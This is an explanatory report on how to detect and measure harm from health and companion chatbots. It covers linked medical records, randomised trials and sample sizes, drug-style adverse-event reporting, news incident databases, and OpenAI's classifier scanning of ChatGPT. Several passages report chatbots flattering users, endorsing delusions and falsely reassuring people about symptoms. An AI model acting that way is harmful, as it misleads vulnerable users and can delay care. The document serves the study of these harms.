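The Danish researchers had medical records but not the chatbot conversations, which companies usually hold without the matching records. To link the two, the chatbot provider would ask users for permission, match each person to a hospital or insurance record, and look for outcomes chosen in advance, such as a cancer diagnosis in the following year. Someone would then compare the stage of each cancer with what the chatbot had advised.

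Brodeur and colleagues did this for 98 patients, with consent. OpenAI could do it on a larger scale by asking users for permission to check the records they have already connected to ChatGPT and learn whether its answers were wrong. Apple's participants can share laboratory results, which would show some harms that people don't notice, such as worsening kidney function.

A link of this kind would have resolved some of the doubt in the Danish cases, because the researchers could have seen whether delusions came before or after the long conversations. To establish cause, they would also need to know what happened to comparable people who did not get the advice.

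### Similar people, and people chosen by chance

One option is to compare users with similar non-users. For each person who asked a chatbot about rectal bleeding, researchers might find someone who had the same symptom but did not ask, and who was the same age and sex, had the same illnesses and had seen a doctor as often in the past year. If the users' cancers were found later on average, the chatbot would be a possible cause of the delay.

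Medical records leave out information needed to compare chatbot users with non-users. People who ask a chatbot may worry more and so see a doctor sooner, or they may ask because they dislike doctors and so see one later. Non-users with a symptom appear in the records only if they saw someone about it, so the comparison would leave out those who stayed at home and make the chatbot look worse than it is. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find for health chatbots.

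Random assignment avoids these problems because it spreads worried users and users who avoid doctors about equally between the groups being compared. A provider could give a new model to a randomly chosen group of users first and leave the rest on the old one for a few months. It would have to choose the outcomes beforehand, follow both groups in the same way, and agree on how large a difference would halt the release.

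*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a wellbeing app, included everyone assigned to the app in its analysis, however little they used it. This approach is called *intention to treat*. If researchers left out people who stopped using a chatbot, they might miss those who stopped because its advice had hurt them.

Google's SymptomAI study assigned people at random, so it could compare the five versions fairly, but it measured accuracy and not harm. In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, to compare Google's AI with standard practice in online care. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that trial as ongoing. Its patients will have agreed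 to take part and will be dealing with a healthcare provider, so it will resemble a doctor's appointment more than a question to a general chatbot.

### How many people a comparison needs

Two groups will usually differ by chance in their number of cancers or hospital stays, even if they receive identical advice. A study must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance.

Let *p* be the usual share of people who suffer the outcome and *n* the number of people in each group. The share observed in one group varies by chance around *p*, with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The difference between the two groups has twice that variance. The square root of this doubled variance, √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is the standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance.

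Researchers usually take a difference seriously if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, since chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. For a study to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference *d* has to be about 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives 2.8² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², or about

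*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

For an outcome that normally affects 1 in 1,000 people, a 10% increase brings the rate to 1.1 per 1,000, so *d* is 0.0001. The formula gives 16 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0001², or about 1.6 million people in each group.

| Usual rate of the outcome | People needed in each group to detect a 10% increase | Cases normally expected in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 14,400 | 1,440 |
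| 1 in 100 | 160,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 million | 1,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 million | 1,600 |

The last column shows why studies of rare harms must be so large. To detect a 10% increase, each group needs about 1,600 cases, however many people it takes to find them. Larger effects need far fewer people, because the formula divides by *d* squared. For a doubling from 1 to 2 per 1,000, it gives 16,000 people per group. That is lower than the 23,500 given earlier for audits, because the formula ignores the greater variation in the group with more cases.

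None of the existing studies is nearly large enough to detect small effects. Each version of SymptomAI had about 2,800 users, so the study could reliably detect a change in an outcome that affects 1 in 1,000 people only if it became roughly five times as common. If Apple reached 200,000 people and randomly gave half of them a different version, it could detect an increase of about 44% in the same outcome. If only 37% of them kept answering, as in the Character.AI study, the increase would have to be about 76%.

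OpenAI could reach the necessary numbers, since two groups of 1.6 million people are about 1% of those who ask ChatGPT about health in a week. But if it randomly assigned all kinds of users and only a quarter of them asked about health, the 10% increase would shrink to 2.5% across the whole group. Detecting a difference a quarter of the size takes 16 times as many people, or about 26 million per group. Randomly assigning people when they first ask a health question would avoid this.

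Researchers can also study people at higher risk. If late diagnoses affected 1 in 100 of those who ask about rectal bleeding (an invented figure), 160,000 people in each group would be enough. Or researchers can measure a more common event that can lead to the harm, such as a delay in seeing a doctor. If half of these people normally see a doctor within a month, a study with only 1,600 people per group could detect a fall from 50% to 45%. That fall would not prove that anybody's cancer was found late, but it would give a provider good reason to act without waiting for late diagnoses.

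### Compared with what

Randomly comparing two versions of a chatbot shows which is safer. If both miss the same cancers, the comparison shows no difference, and the provider might wrongly conclude that there is no problem. To find out whether the chatbot does more harm than good, researchers have to compare its users with people who get advice elsewhere or get none.

The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about a symptom are diagnosed late, compared with 5 in 1,000 who search the web and 1 in 1,000 who call a nurse (again, invented figures). Using the chatbot would help people who would otherwise have searched the web and harm those who would have called the nurse. Reiter argues that people who switch from TikTok to a chatbot for health information are probably safer. He may be right, but the same may not be true of people who switch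 from a pharmacist.

A group with no advice at all is hard to create. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to one of three styles of AI or to no AI. The three AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks and reported how they acted on the advice. The fourth group only completed surveys at the beginning and the end. This comparison is closer to the right one than almost any other, but any difference could come partly from spending 12 sessions thinking about a problem rather than from the AI. Researchers also can't stop people in the "no AI" group from using ChatGPT at home or reading AI-written summaries in web search results.

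For most health questions, the fairest comparison is probably with whatever people would have done otherwise, as in the Oxford study, where the control group used its usual methods. People's usual methods change over time, so a comparison with web searches from 2022 becomes less and less useful for judging what chatbot users are giving up.

### When benefits hide the harms

Subtracting the 32 Danish patients who seemed to benefit from the 38 who seemed to be harmed wouldn't give a meaningful measure of net harm, because one patient's relief from loneliness doesn't make up for another's delusions. Staff may also have been less likely to record that a chatbot had helped a patient understand a diagnosis, so benefits may be undercounted more than harms.

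The same problem arises in large studies that look only at the total. Suppose 1,000 people in a group would normally be diagnosed late. A chatbot sends 200 of them to a doctor in time, but falsely reassures 100 others who would have gone by themselves. The total falls to 900, and the study correctly reports 10% fewer late diagnoses. The provider should keep the chatbot, but should also find out what the chatbot told the 100, because it could fix those answers without losing the benefit. To find them, researchers would need to read the conversations of people diagnosed late in both groups, or break down the results by symptom, age and type of advice. Breaking down the results requires an even larger study, because each subgroup has fewer cases.

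### What the links reveal

Linking chats to medical records exposes more about a person than either does alone. For example, a record might show that a patient had an abortion, and her chats might reveal whom she was hiding it from. Researchers also need an identifier for each person, at least until they have matched the chats to the records.

In Boston, a hospital staff member removed identifying details from every transcript by hand, and a colleague checked the result before anything went to Google. This protects 100 people well but would be far too slow for 3.2 million. Apple says it anonymises participants' data before the data reach an outside cloud provider. This protects participants, but without a key to their identities, nobody can match them to a hospital record two years later.

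It would be safer for an independent body to hold the key that links the two sets of records. The provider would send it a code for each user and the type of advice given, and the hospital would send the same code with a yes or no for each outcome. Neither would see the other's text. Nobody could tell from a "yes" what went wrong, so somebody would still have to read the conversations behind the unexpected results.

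Asking for consent also changes who is in a study. Danish law allows such research on records without patients' consent if the authorities approve, so the Danish researchers could include everyone, though they had to search the psychiatric notes of nearly 54,000 people to find 38. The Boston researchers asked everyone for consent, and their participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. A study of linked chats that relied on consent would probably lose many of the people with the most to hide, including anyone who, like Wan, was keeping a change in medication from their doctor.

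## Harm reports collected the way drug regulators collect them: the Human Line Project

Follow-up studies can detect harm only among the people they enrol. Drug regulators also accept reports from anyone who suspects that a medicine has hurt somebody. These reports cost little to collect and can reveal reactions too rare to show up in trials. No comparable system seems to exist for general chatbots. The closest equivalent is a set of 185 accounts collected by the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group, and analysed by researchers at King's College London.

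### How a drug report becomes a warning

If a woman in the UK develops a severe rash a week after starting a new medicine, she or her doctor can report it through the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In its guide *The Yellow Card scheme*, the MHRA asks for reports of all suspected reactions to medicines under additional monitoring, which carry a black triangle on their leaflets, and all serious suspected reactions to established medicines. The person reporting only needs to suspect that the medicine caused the reaction.

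In the US, she could report the rash to the FDA or to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to pass the report on to the FDA, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and not already on the label. For years these reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026 the agency began replacing FAERS and its other databases with a single system. The FDA had been receiving about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, which also covered products such as vaccines, cosmetics and animal food.

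Under international rules, a valid report needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspected medicine and at least one suspected reaction. The patient's age, sex or initials are enough, because the aim is to show that a real person was affected. A general claim such as "these pills make people ill" would not count. A valid report can still lack details needed to judge the cause, such as the dose or the dates.

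Staff then translate the reporter's words into standard terms from MedDRA, a medical dictionary. "Came out in hives" and "itchy welts all over" both become *urticaria*, so a computer can count them together. Countries also pool their reports in the World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, which had received 35 million by July 2023, according to *Governing AI for Pharmacovigilance in Low-Income Countries*.

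When a reaction turns up unusually often with one medicine, specialists treat it as a signal. They read the individual reports, remove duplicates, look for other explanations and check trials or medical records. The FDA publishes a list of *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* while it is still evaluating them, and listing a drug does not mean the agency has concluded that it causes the reaction. If the evidence supports the link, the regulator can change the leaflet, write to doctors, restrict the medicine or take it off the market.

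### Comparing proportions instead of rates

Regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they can't calculate how often it causes a rash. They can still check whether rashes make up an unusually large share of the reports about it. The same comparison would work for chatbots. In an invented example, a regulator has received 4,000 harm reports, 600 of them about chatbot A.

| | Stopped medication | Other harms | All reports | Share about stopped medication |
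|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 570 | 600 | 5.0% |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 3,340 | 3,400 | 1.76% |

The *proportional reporting ratio* is the first share divided by the second, which is 5.0% ÷ 1.76%, or about 2.8. If chatbot A had the same share as the others, it would have about 11 reports of stopped medication instead of 30. A common rule in drug safety is to look further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. This statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and here it is about 24.

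The regulator doesn't need to know the number of users because it cancels out. Suppose chatbot A has *N* users, a fraction *h* of them are harmed by stopping medication and a fraction *k* in other ways, and people report a fraction *s* of all harms. The regulator receives *Nhs* reports of stopped medication and *N*(*h* + *k*)*s* reports in total. Dividing the first number by the second gives *h*/(*h* + *k*), which doesn't depend on *N* or *s*.

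For the same reason, the ratio doesn't show how often harm occurs. If chatbot A had 10 million users and people reported one in ten harms, the 30 reports would represent 300 harms, or 3 per 100,000 users. If it had 300 million users and people reported half of all harms, the same 30 reports would represent 60 harms, or 0.02 per 100,000 users. The ratio would be 2.8 in both cases, although the risk would be 150 times as high in the first.

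The ratio can also move when the danger hasn't changed:

| What changes for chatbot A | Stopped medication | All reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 600 | 2.8 |
| It gets twice as many users | 60 | 1,200 | 2.8 |
| Press coverage doubles the reports of stopped medication | 60 | 630 | 5.4 |
| The provider fixes half of the other harms | 30 | 315 | 5.4 |
| Reports of other harms double | 30 | 1,170 | 1.5 |

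In the last row, the signal has dropped below the threshold because there are so many complaints about something else. Drug-safety specialists call this *masking*. It could easily happen with chatbots, where many reports about delusions might hide a smaller number about medicines. Assessors can look for masked signals by leaving the most common complaint out of the calculation for every product.

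This comparison cannot detect a fault that all chatbots share. If every chatbot encouraged people to stop their medication equally often, each one's ratio would be 1, however many people were harmed.

The comparison also needs many reports. With 30 out of 600 against 60 out of 3,400, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 4.4. With a tenth as many reports (3 out of 60 against 6 out of 340), the ratio is still 2.8, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 11, so chance could explain it. Several thousand reports would therefore be a reasonable minimum for a problem this uncommon, and nobody has collected that many from chatbot users in a standard form.

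### What 185 people reported

Etienne Brisson, a business coach from Quebec, founded the Human Line Project in the summer of 2025. Futurism reported that a relative or friend of his had spent weeks in hospital under a court order after a crisis involving ChatGPT. According to Michigan Public (2026), the group began with a handful of people talking on Reddit and had around 200 members by January. Some members had been through what they call "spirals", in which a user comes to believe they have made a great discovery or that the machine is conscious, and others were friends and relatives of people who had.

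Between August 7, 2025 and February 2, 2026, visitors to the Human Line Project's website could fill in a form about harm to their own mental health or someone else's. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. They started with 237 responses and removed those that were empty, duplicated or too short to use. This left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 second-hand ones, the latter mostly from close relatives and partners.

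Two raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 102 of the 185 accounts (55%) clearly described delusions, and that the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs in 50 of those 102. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious.

| Outcome | Accounts (of 185) |
|---|---|
| Social isolation | 105 |
| Relationship breakdown | 61 |
| Admission to hospital | 39 |
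| Job loss | 31 |
| Financial loss | 17 |
| Recovery | 8 |
| Death by suicide | 4 |

The two raters agreed about delusions in 71% of accounts, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this, was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Morrin and colleagues call this moderate and suggest that short accounts often didn't say how firmly the person held a belief. Kappa was 0.74 for admission to hospital and 1 for death by suicide, but only 0.35 for whether the mental illness was new. So the counts of concrete events are fairly reliable, but the finding that 45% of accounts described a suspected first illness is much less reliable.

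The form's questions also affected the results. Relatives had to say whether the person had isolated themselves, and 84% of their accounts mentioned isolation, compared with 31% of first-hand ones. Relatives were not asked about earlier diagnoses, which appear in 9% of their accounts and 55% of first-hand ones. The overall figure of 32% for previous mental illness is therefore probably too low, and could easily give readers the impression that most of these people had been well before.

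Some of the gap may be real. Relatives' accounts mentioned a loss of insight (not recognising that one is ill) almost three times as often as first-hand accounts did. People who have lost insight are unlikely to fill in a form about their delusions, so a scheme that accepted only first-hand reports would miss many of the most serious cases.

In most of the 86 accounts that gave a starting month, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April OpenAI acknowledged that a ChatGPT update was too flattering, and that the chatbot gained a memory across conversations the same month. But they caution that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The survey's timing could also have produced it, since the form opened in August and people tend to report recent events. People whose troubles began in December also had only weeks to recognise them and find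 the website.

A comparison with other chatbots would help, because an update to ChatGPT should not affect people who use something else. But only 59 accounts did not involve ChatGPT. If they gave dates as often as the rest, about 27 would be usable, which is too few to show whether the timing differed.

Morrin and colleagues describe their results as "preliminary signal detection" and not as evidence of how common these harms are or what caused them, which seems right. The signal has some independent support, because delusions were also the most common problem in the Danish psychiatric notes, which didn't rely on people volunteering reports. Delusions made up 11 of 38 cases there, a much smaller share than among people who had sought out a group for spirals.

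The study is less informative about ordinary bad advice. Only 15% of the accounts cited advice as a reason for using the chatbot. The relatives' form listed harms such as psychosis, addiction, divorce and loss of a home, but had no box for a late diagnosis or a medicine stopped by mistake. Bowen Wan's parents could have ticked "Deaths", but would have had to use the box about changes in her behaviour to explain the rest.

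### Where chatbots differ from drugs

When a report names a 200-milligram lamotrigine tablet, an assessor knows what the patient took and can treat two such reports as describing the same exposure. Two reports that name ChatGPT may describe completely different exposures, such as one wrong answer about a rash and a thousand messages about a secret mission. They can be compared only if someone also codes what the person asked, what the chatbot answered and what the person did next.

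Chatbots also change without notice. Regulators handle a similar problem with vaccines and other biological medicines by asking reporters for the brand and batch number. Few users know which version of a chatbot they were using, but the provider can look it up if the report includes the date and time. In its form for relatives, the Human Line Project asked which platform the person had used and when the harm happened, but did not ask about the model. Of the 185 accounts, 99 had no month of onset.

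ChatGPT appeared in 126 of the 185 accounts, a share that few drugs reach in reports to drug regulators. Morrin and colleagues suggest that this may only reflect how many people use it. A proportional ratio corrects for the number of users, but it needs enough reports about other products. If accounts of stopped medication made up the same shares here as in the invented example, there would be about six for ChatGPT and one for all the other products combined. It would probably be more useful to check whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of ChatGPT's reports after a new model is released than before.

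The most serious difference is that patients know they have taken a drug. A man who gets a rash after starting a new tablet can suspect the tablet, and the leaflet lists rashes. The man in the invented bowel cancer case has no reason to suspect the answer that reassured him. The Yellow Card scheme's advice on software covers this kind of harm, but somebody still has to notice the harm to report it. One example in the advice, reported in Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*, is a user who does not seek medical help because of a self-testing device's result.

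Harm from a chatbot is in one way easier to investigate than harm from a drug, because the conversation log shows exactly what the user and the chatbot said, if the user still has it and is willing to share it.

### Missing reports and sudden floods

Most drug reactions never reach a regulator. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had compared reported reactions with those found by looking for them directly. The median estimate was that 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Across that range, 30 reports could represent anywhere from about 170 to 1,500 harms. An estimate of total harms based on the number of reports could therefore be wrong by a factor of nine, even for drugs, which have had reporting schemes for decades.

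Nobody has measured the equivalent for chatbots, but there are reasons to expect it to be worse. Pulse reports that by August 2025 the MHRA had searched its Yellow Card database for harm from AI scribes, which write up doctors' appointments, and found no reports, even though the scheme already accepted reports about software and AI and the people using scribes were doctors. One GP commented under the article that he wouldn't report a mistake he had spotted in his own first draft and saw no reason to treat an AI's draft differently. That may explain much of the lack of reports, since a mistake corrected in time hurts nobody. But it also means the regulator doesn't learn which mistakes the software keeps making.

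Even researchers running trials often say little about harm. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) cites a review in which only 26% of trials of these technologies reported adverse events in their main publication.

Publicity, by contrast, can raise the ratio without any increase in harm. The FDA lists it, along with how long a product has been on sale, among the things that influence whether people report. In the third row of the table of changes above, a newspaper article about one death raises the ratio from 2.8 to 5.4.

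Assessors can partly correct for publicity by sorting reports by the date of the harm instead of the date they arrived. If reports increase after an article is published, and the extra ones mostly describe harms from before it, the article probably prompted them. These reports are still useful because they may describe real harms that nobody had connected to the chatbot.

A well-known case can also be counted several times. OpenVigil, a tool for analysing drug reports, warns users of this with an example in which 13 reports came from only 3 patients. Wan's parents, her specialist, the company and a concerned reader could all have reported her death, and without a name or exact date it might not be obvious that all four were describing the same person.

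### Extending Yellow Card or building something new

Ruani asks in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* why AI health advice has no equivalent of drug-safety monitoring. The UK already has much of such a system. In its 2025 report, the MHRA gives AI therapy chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts or delusions as an example of what manufacturers should report. In January 2026 it told the public that they could report harm from regulated mental health apps through Yellow Card.

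An app that claims to treat depression is regulated as a medical device, even if it has only 5,000 users. An app that offers general wellbeing support usually isn't, and neither is a general chatbot whose maker says it is not for diagnosis or treatment, such as ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. *New guidance on safe use of mental health apps*, from the counsellors' association BACP, warns that many people are turning to products that fall outside these rules.

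The simplest proposal is to let Yellow Card accept reports about any chatbot that has given health advice. The scheme already accepts reports about nicotine e-cigarettes, which are mostly sold as ordinary consumer goods. Collecting reports doesn't require the power to ban a product, so the scheme could cover chatbots even if, as one objection goes, the MHRA has no authority over products that aren't medical devices. A published signal would at least put pressure on the provider and help testers decide what to look for.

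The scheme could receive more complaints about trivial mistakes than it can handle if it asks people to report every inaccuracy, as the MHRA has asked GPs to do with the AI tools they use in practice. To avoid this, it could ask the public to report only injuries, near misses and wrong advice on serious matters. Storing the reports need not be expensive. The FDA's old databases cost about $37 million a year to run, or about $6 per report, excluding the cost of the specialists who read them.

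Yellow Card would be a poor place to report bad legal advice, because a medicines regulator cannot judge whether a chatbot has misled a landlord about housing vouchers or a woman about her benefits. A dedicated scheme could accept reports of all kinds of harm and use a form designed around conversations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the request of the state's governor, recommended a government-run system for AI that would collect adverse event reports from companies or other reporters and might keep reporters anonymous.

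A new scheme would still need people to report to it. *Waldo*, a paper on detecting adverse events automatically in people's own accounts, notes that the FDA introduced a form for consumers in 2007 and that most of the public still hasn't heard of it. Up to 98% of reports about medical devices come from the manufacturers. Chatbot providers hold most of the complaints about their products, so a scheme that relied on volunteers would lack company reports, the main source for devices. Reiter argues that governments should make providers report safety problems and also make reporting easy for users. A purely voluntary effort can also be fragile. In The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Brisson says he is paying for the Human Line Project out of the proceeds of earlier businesses and could continue for about another year and a half.

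Psychiatrists also disagree about what to count. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) considers whether "AI psychosis" should become a recognised condition. A shared definition would help regulators log cases the way they log drug side effects. But the name assumes that the AI was the cause, which nobody has established. Recognising the condition could also turn a pattern drawn from anecdotes into a diagnosis too soon, and it might distract from harms that don't involve psychosis.

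A reporting scheme doesn't need to settle this. Drug reports list "rash" and "started medicine X on Monday" as separate facts, and assessors decide later whether they are connected. A chatbot report could likewise list delusions, heavy use and the dates, without a diagnosis that combines them.

Extending Yellow Card to health advice first seems sensible, because doctors already know the scheme and some can report from their patient-record software. A doctor who learns that a patient stopped a drug on a chatbot's advice could report it before the next appointment. Legal and financial harms would need a separate route, perhaps through the bodies that already handle consumer complaints.

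The MHRA appears to be moving in this direction only for products it regulates. In its October 2026 strategy, the agency promises to simplify Yellow Card reporting and use AI to spot safety problems earlier (Marshall, 2026, *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information*). It has also announced a *Patient safety essay competition* for medical and pharmacy students on how patients and professionals could better detect and report harms from AI medical devices.

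### Databases built from the news

Two public collections of AI incidents already cover chatbots of every kind. A nonprofit maintains the AI Incident Database, which consists mainly of news stories that people submit and editors group into incidents. Reiter describes the database as much larger than the Human Line collection but less carefully edited. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers news articles and uses AI to classify them.

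News reports are quick and public, and a journalist has usually checked at least some of the facts. But journalists choose very different cases from the ones people report on a form. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 articles about psychiatric harm linked to chatbots. These articles described only 36 separate cases, so counting articles would roughly double the number of cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 (57%) concerned a death by suicide. In the Human Line accounts, the share was 4 of 185 (2%).

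Neither figure shows how often harmed users die, because both depend on who came forward or which stories editors chose to publish. The difference between them does show how strongly the collection method affects which harms seem most common. A regulator relying only on news reports would focus mostly on suicide and might put all its effort into crisis warnings. With only the Human Line accounts, it would worry about delusions and broken relationships. It would learn little about missed cancers from either source.

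News articles also tend to leave out the information an assessor most needs. Only 4 of the 71 mentioned that something other than the chatbot might explain the harm, and only one drew mainly on police or medical records. Chung and colleagues found that lawsuits drive much of the coverage, because a complaint gives journalists names, documents and a story. A news database therefore consists largely of cases that lawyers have selected.

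A further problem with the OECD's monitor is that its entries can represent very different things. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* is a single "incident" based on coverage of the study of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. The study's 38 cases of apparent harm count as one incident, the same as a story about one person. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, chatbot use has "directly led to worsening mental health conditions", although the Danish researchers could not establish cause.

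Another entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), collects general articles about the dangers of chatbots, and these may well describe people who already appear in other entries. A rising number of entries could mean more harm, more journalists covering the subject, or many newspapers reporting on the same study. The proportional reporting ratio would mean little here because it depends on each report describing one patient.

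These databases are most useful as an index. A tester can find dozens of health chatbot failures in an afternoon and turn each one into a scripted question.

### People who never agreed to be described

Nearly half of the Human Line accounts describe someone other than the writer. They mention psychosis, arrests, debts and involuntary hospital stays, and the people described may not know that the account exists. Requiring their permission would often prevent an account from being collected, because someone in the middle of a delusion would probably refuse, and four of the people described had died.

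Relatives may also have interests of their own. All 11 divorces and all 5 losses of child custody appear in second-hand accounts, and three of those accounts came from former partners. An ex-husband who reports that his ex-wife has become delusional may be worried about her or preparing for a custody hearing. A scheme would have to keep anyone from using its reports as evidence in such a dispute.

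The Human Line Project removed all names and other identifying details before it sent the accounts to London, and the researchers never received any contact information. They have not published the original text either. These measures protect the people described, but without contact information the researchers could not confirm a diagnosis, ask for a missing date or request the conversation. Drug regulators keep enough information to contact the reporter again and remove it from what they publish.

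Conversation logs would settle many of the points these accounts leave uncertain. The raters recorded that the chatbot endorsed the delusions in 49% of the relevant cases, but they could count an endorsement only if the writer mentioned it, so the true figure could be much higher. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports that researchers who read delusional users' chats found that the chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs.

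However, chat logs reveal far more than a form does, including secrets about other people. Someone who confides in a chatbot for a year may have written about a sister's drinking or a colleague's affair. Reporters could submit only the relevant messages, but then they would choose what the assessor sees.

A reasonable compromise would be to ask at first only for the product, the date and time, a short description and permission to request more. The provider would have to preserve the conversation for a fixed period. If similar reports accumulated, the regulator could ask for only the logs behind those few cases.

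## Scanning conversations for signs of danger: OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT

Somebody has to notice an injury and suspect the chatbot before they can report the harm. The provider can look for danger earlier because every message passes through its computers, where a program can check it as it arrives and respond during the conversation. OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations this way, mainly for signs that users may hurt themselves or someone else.

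### From a definition to an alert

Scanning starts with written definitions of what to look for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls these definitions taxonomies, which are detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and which replies are good or bad. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, as well as milder signs such as an isolated delusion.

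A *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, then checks messages against the definition. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. The company also uses reasoning models, which are slower but can take context into account.

The mildest response to a flag is to change the reply. ChatGPT can pass the conversation to a safer model, show a crisis line or suggest a break. More serious flags go to trained staff, who read the conversation and its context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that these reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company tells the police.

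Adults can also name someone for OpenAI to contact. Suppose a woman has chosen her brother, and the system detects that she may be talking seriously about harming herself. ChatGPT tells her that it may notify him and suggests ways she could start a conversation with him. A small team then reviews the case. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under an hour for this review. If the reviewers agree that the case is serious, her brother gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking him to check in. The message includes none of her words. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts.

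A single message may not show that someone is in danger. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller looks ordinary until you know that the same person wrote three days earlier, in another chat, that he could not go on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which a model writes short "safety summaries" that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In the company's tests of danger spread over several conversations, safe replies increased by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, just as it didn't for its fall in flagged factual problems. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and an error in one could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as dangerous until the summary expires.

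### What OpenAI estimated in October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. The last column is calculated from that figure.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
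|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI does not seem to have published newer estimates. If the same shares applied to 1.2 billion weekly users, they would represent 840,000 people in the first row and 1.8 million in each of the others.

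These figures count users who show signs of crisis, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Someone with bipolar disorder who writes to it during a manic episode would count even if every reply were excellent. The double counting that Radar Digital describes also affects the shares. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop can be counted as two users, and if they show signs of crisis only on the phone, only one of the two is counted as being in crisis.

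OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis that might change materially. It didn't publish how many messages it analysed, how often its detector was wrong or how it corrected for mistakes. OpenAI reported that its psychiatrists and psychologists read more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies and agreed in 71–77% of cases on whether a reply was desirable. This doesn't show whether they would have agreed on which users were psychotic or suicidal.

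Even for the replies, the 71–77% agreement overstates reliability, because clinicians would sometimes agree by chance. At 74% agreement, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.48 if each clinician rated half the replies undesirable, and 0.19 if each rated only a fifth undesirable. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 is dangerous, the share OpenAI estimated for psychosis or mania. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These are the same invented rates as earlier, since OpenAI has published neither. In a million messages, the classifier would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, about 1 in 112, would be correct.

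More generally, if *p* is the share of messages that are dangerous, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Half the flags are correct only if the two terms in the denominator are equal, so *f* must be about *ps*. Here that is 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless messages.

Adding a second check is usually easier than building such an accurate classifier. A slower model or a person could review only the 10,089 flagged messages. The table shows what happens if this check recognises 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirms either 1% or 20% of the harmless ones.

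| Stage | Dangerous messages | Harmless messages | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed, if the check passes 1% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Confirmed, if the check passes 20% of false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |

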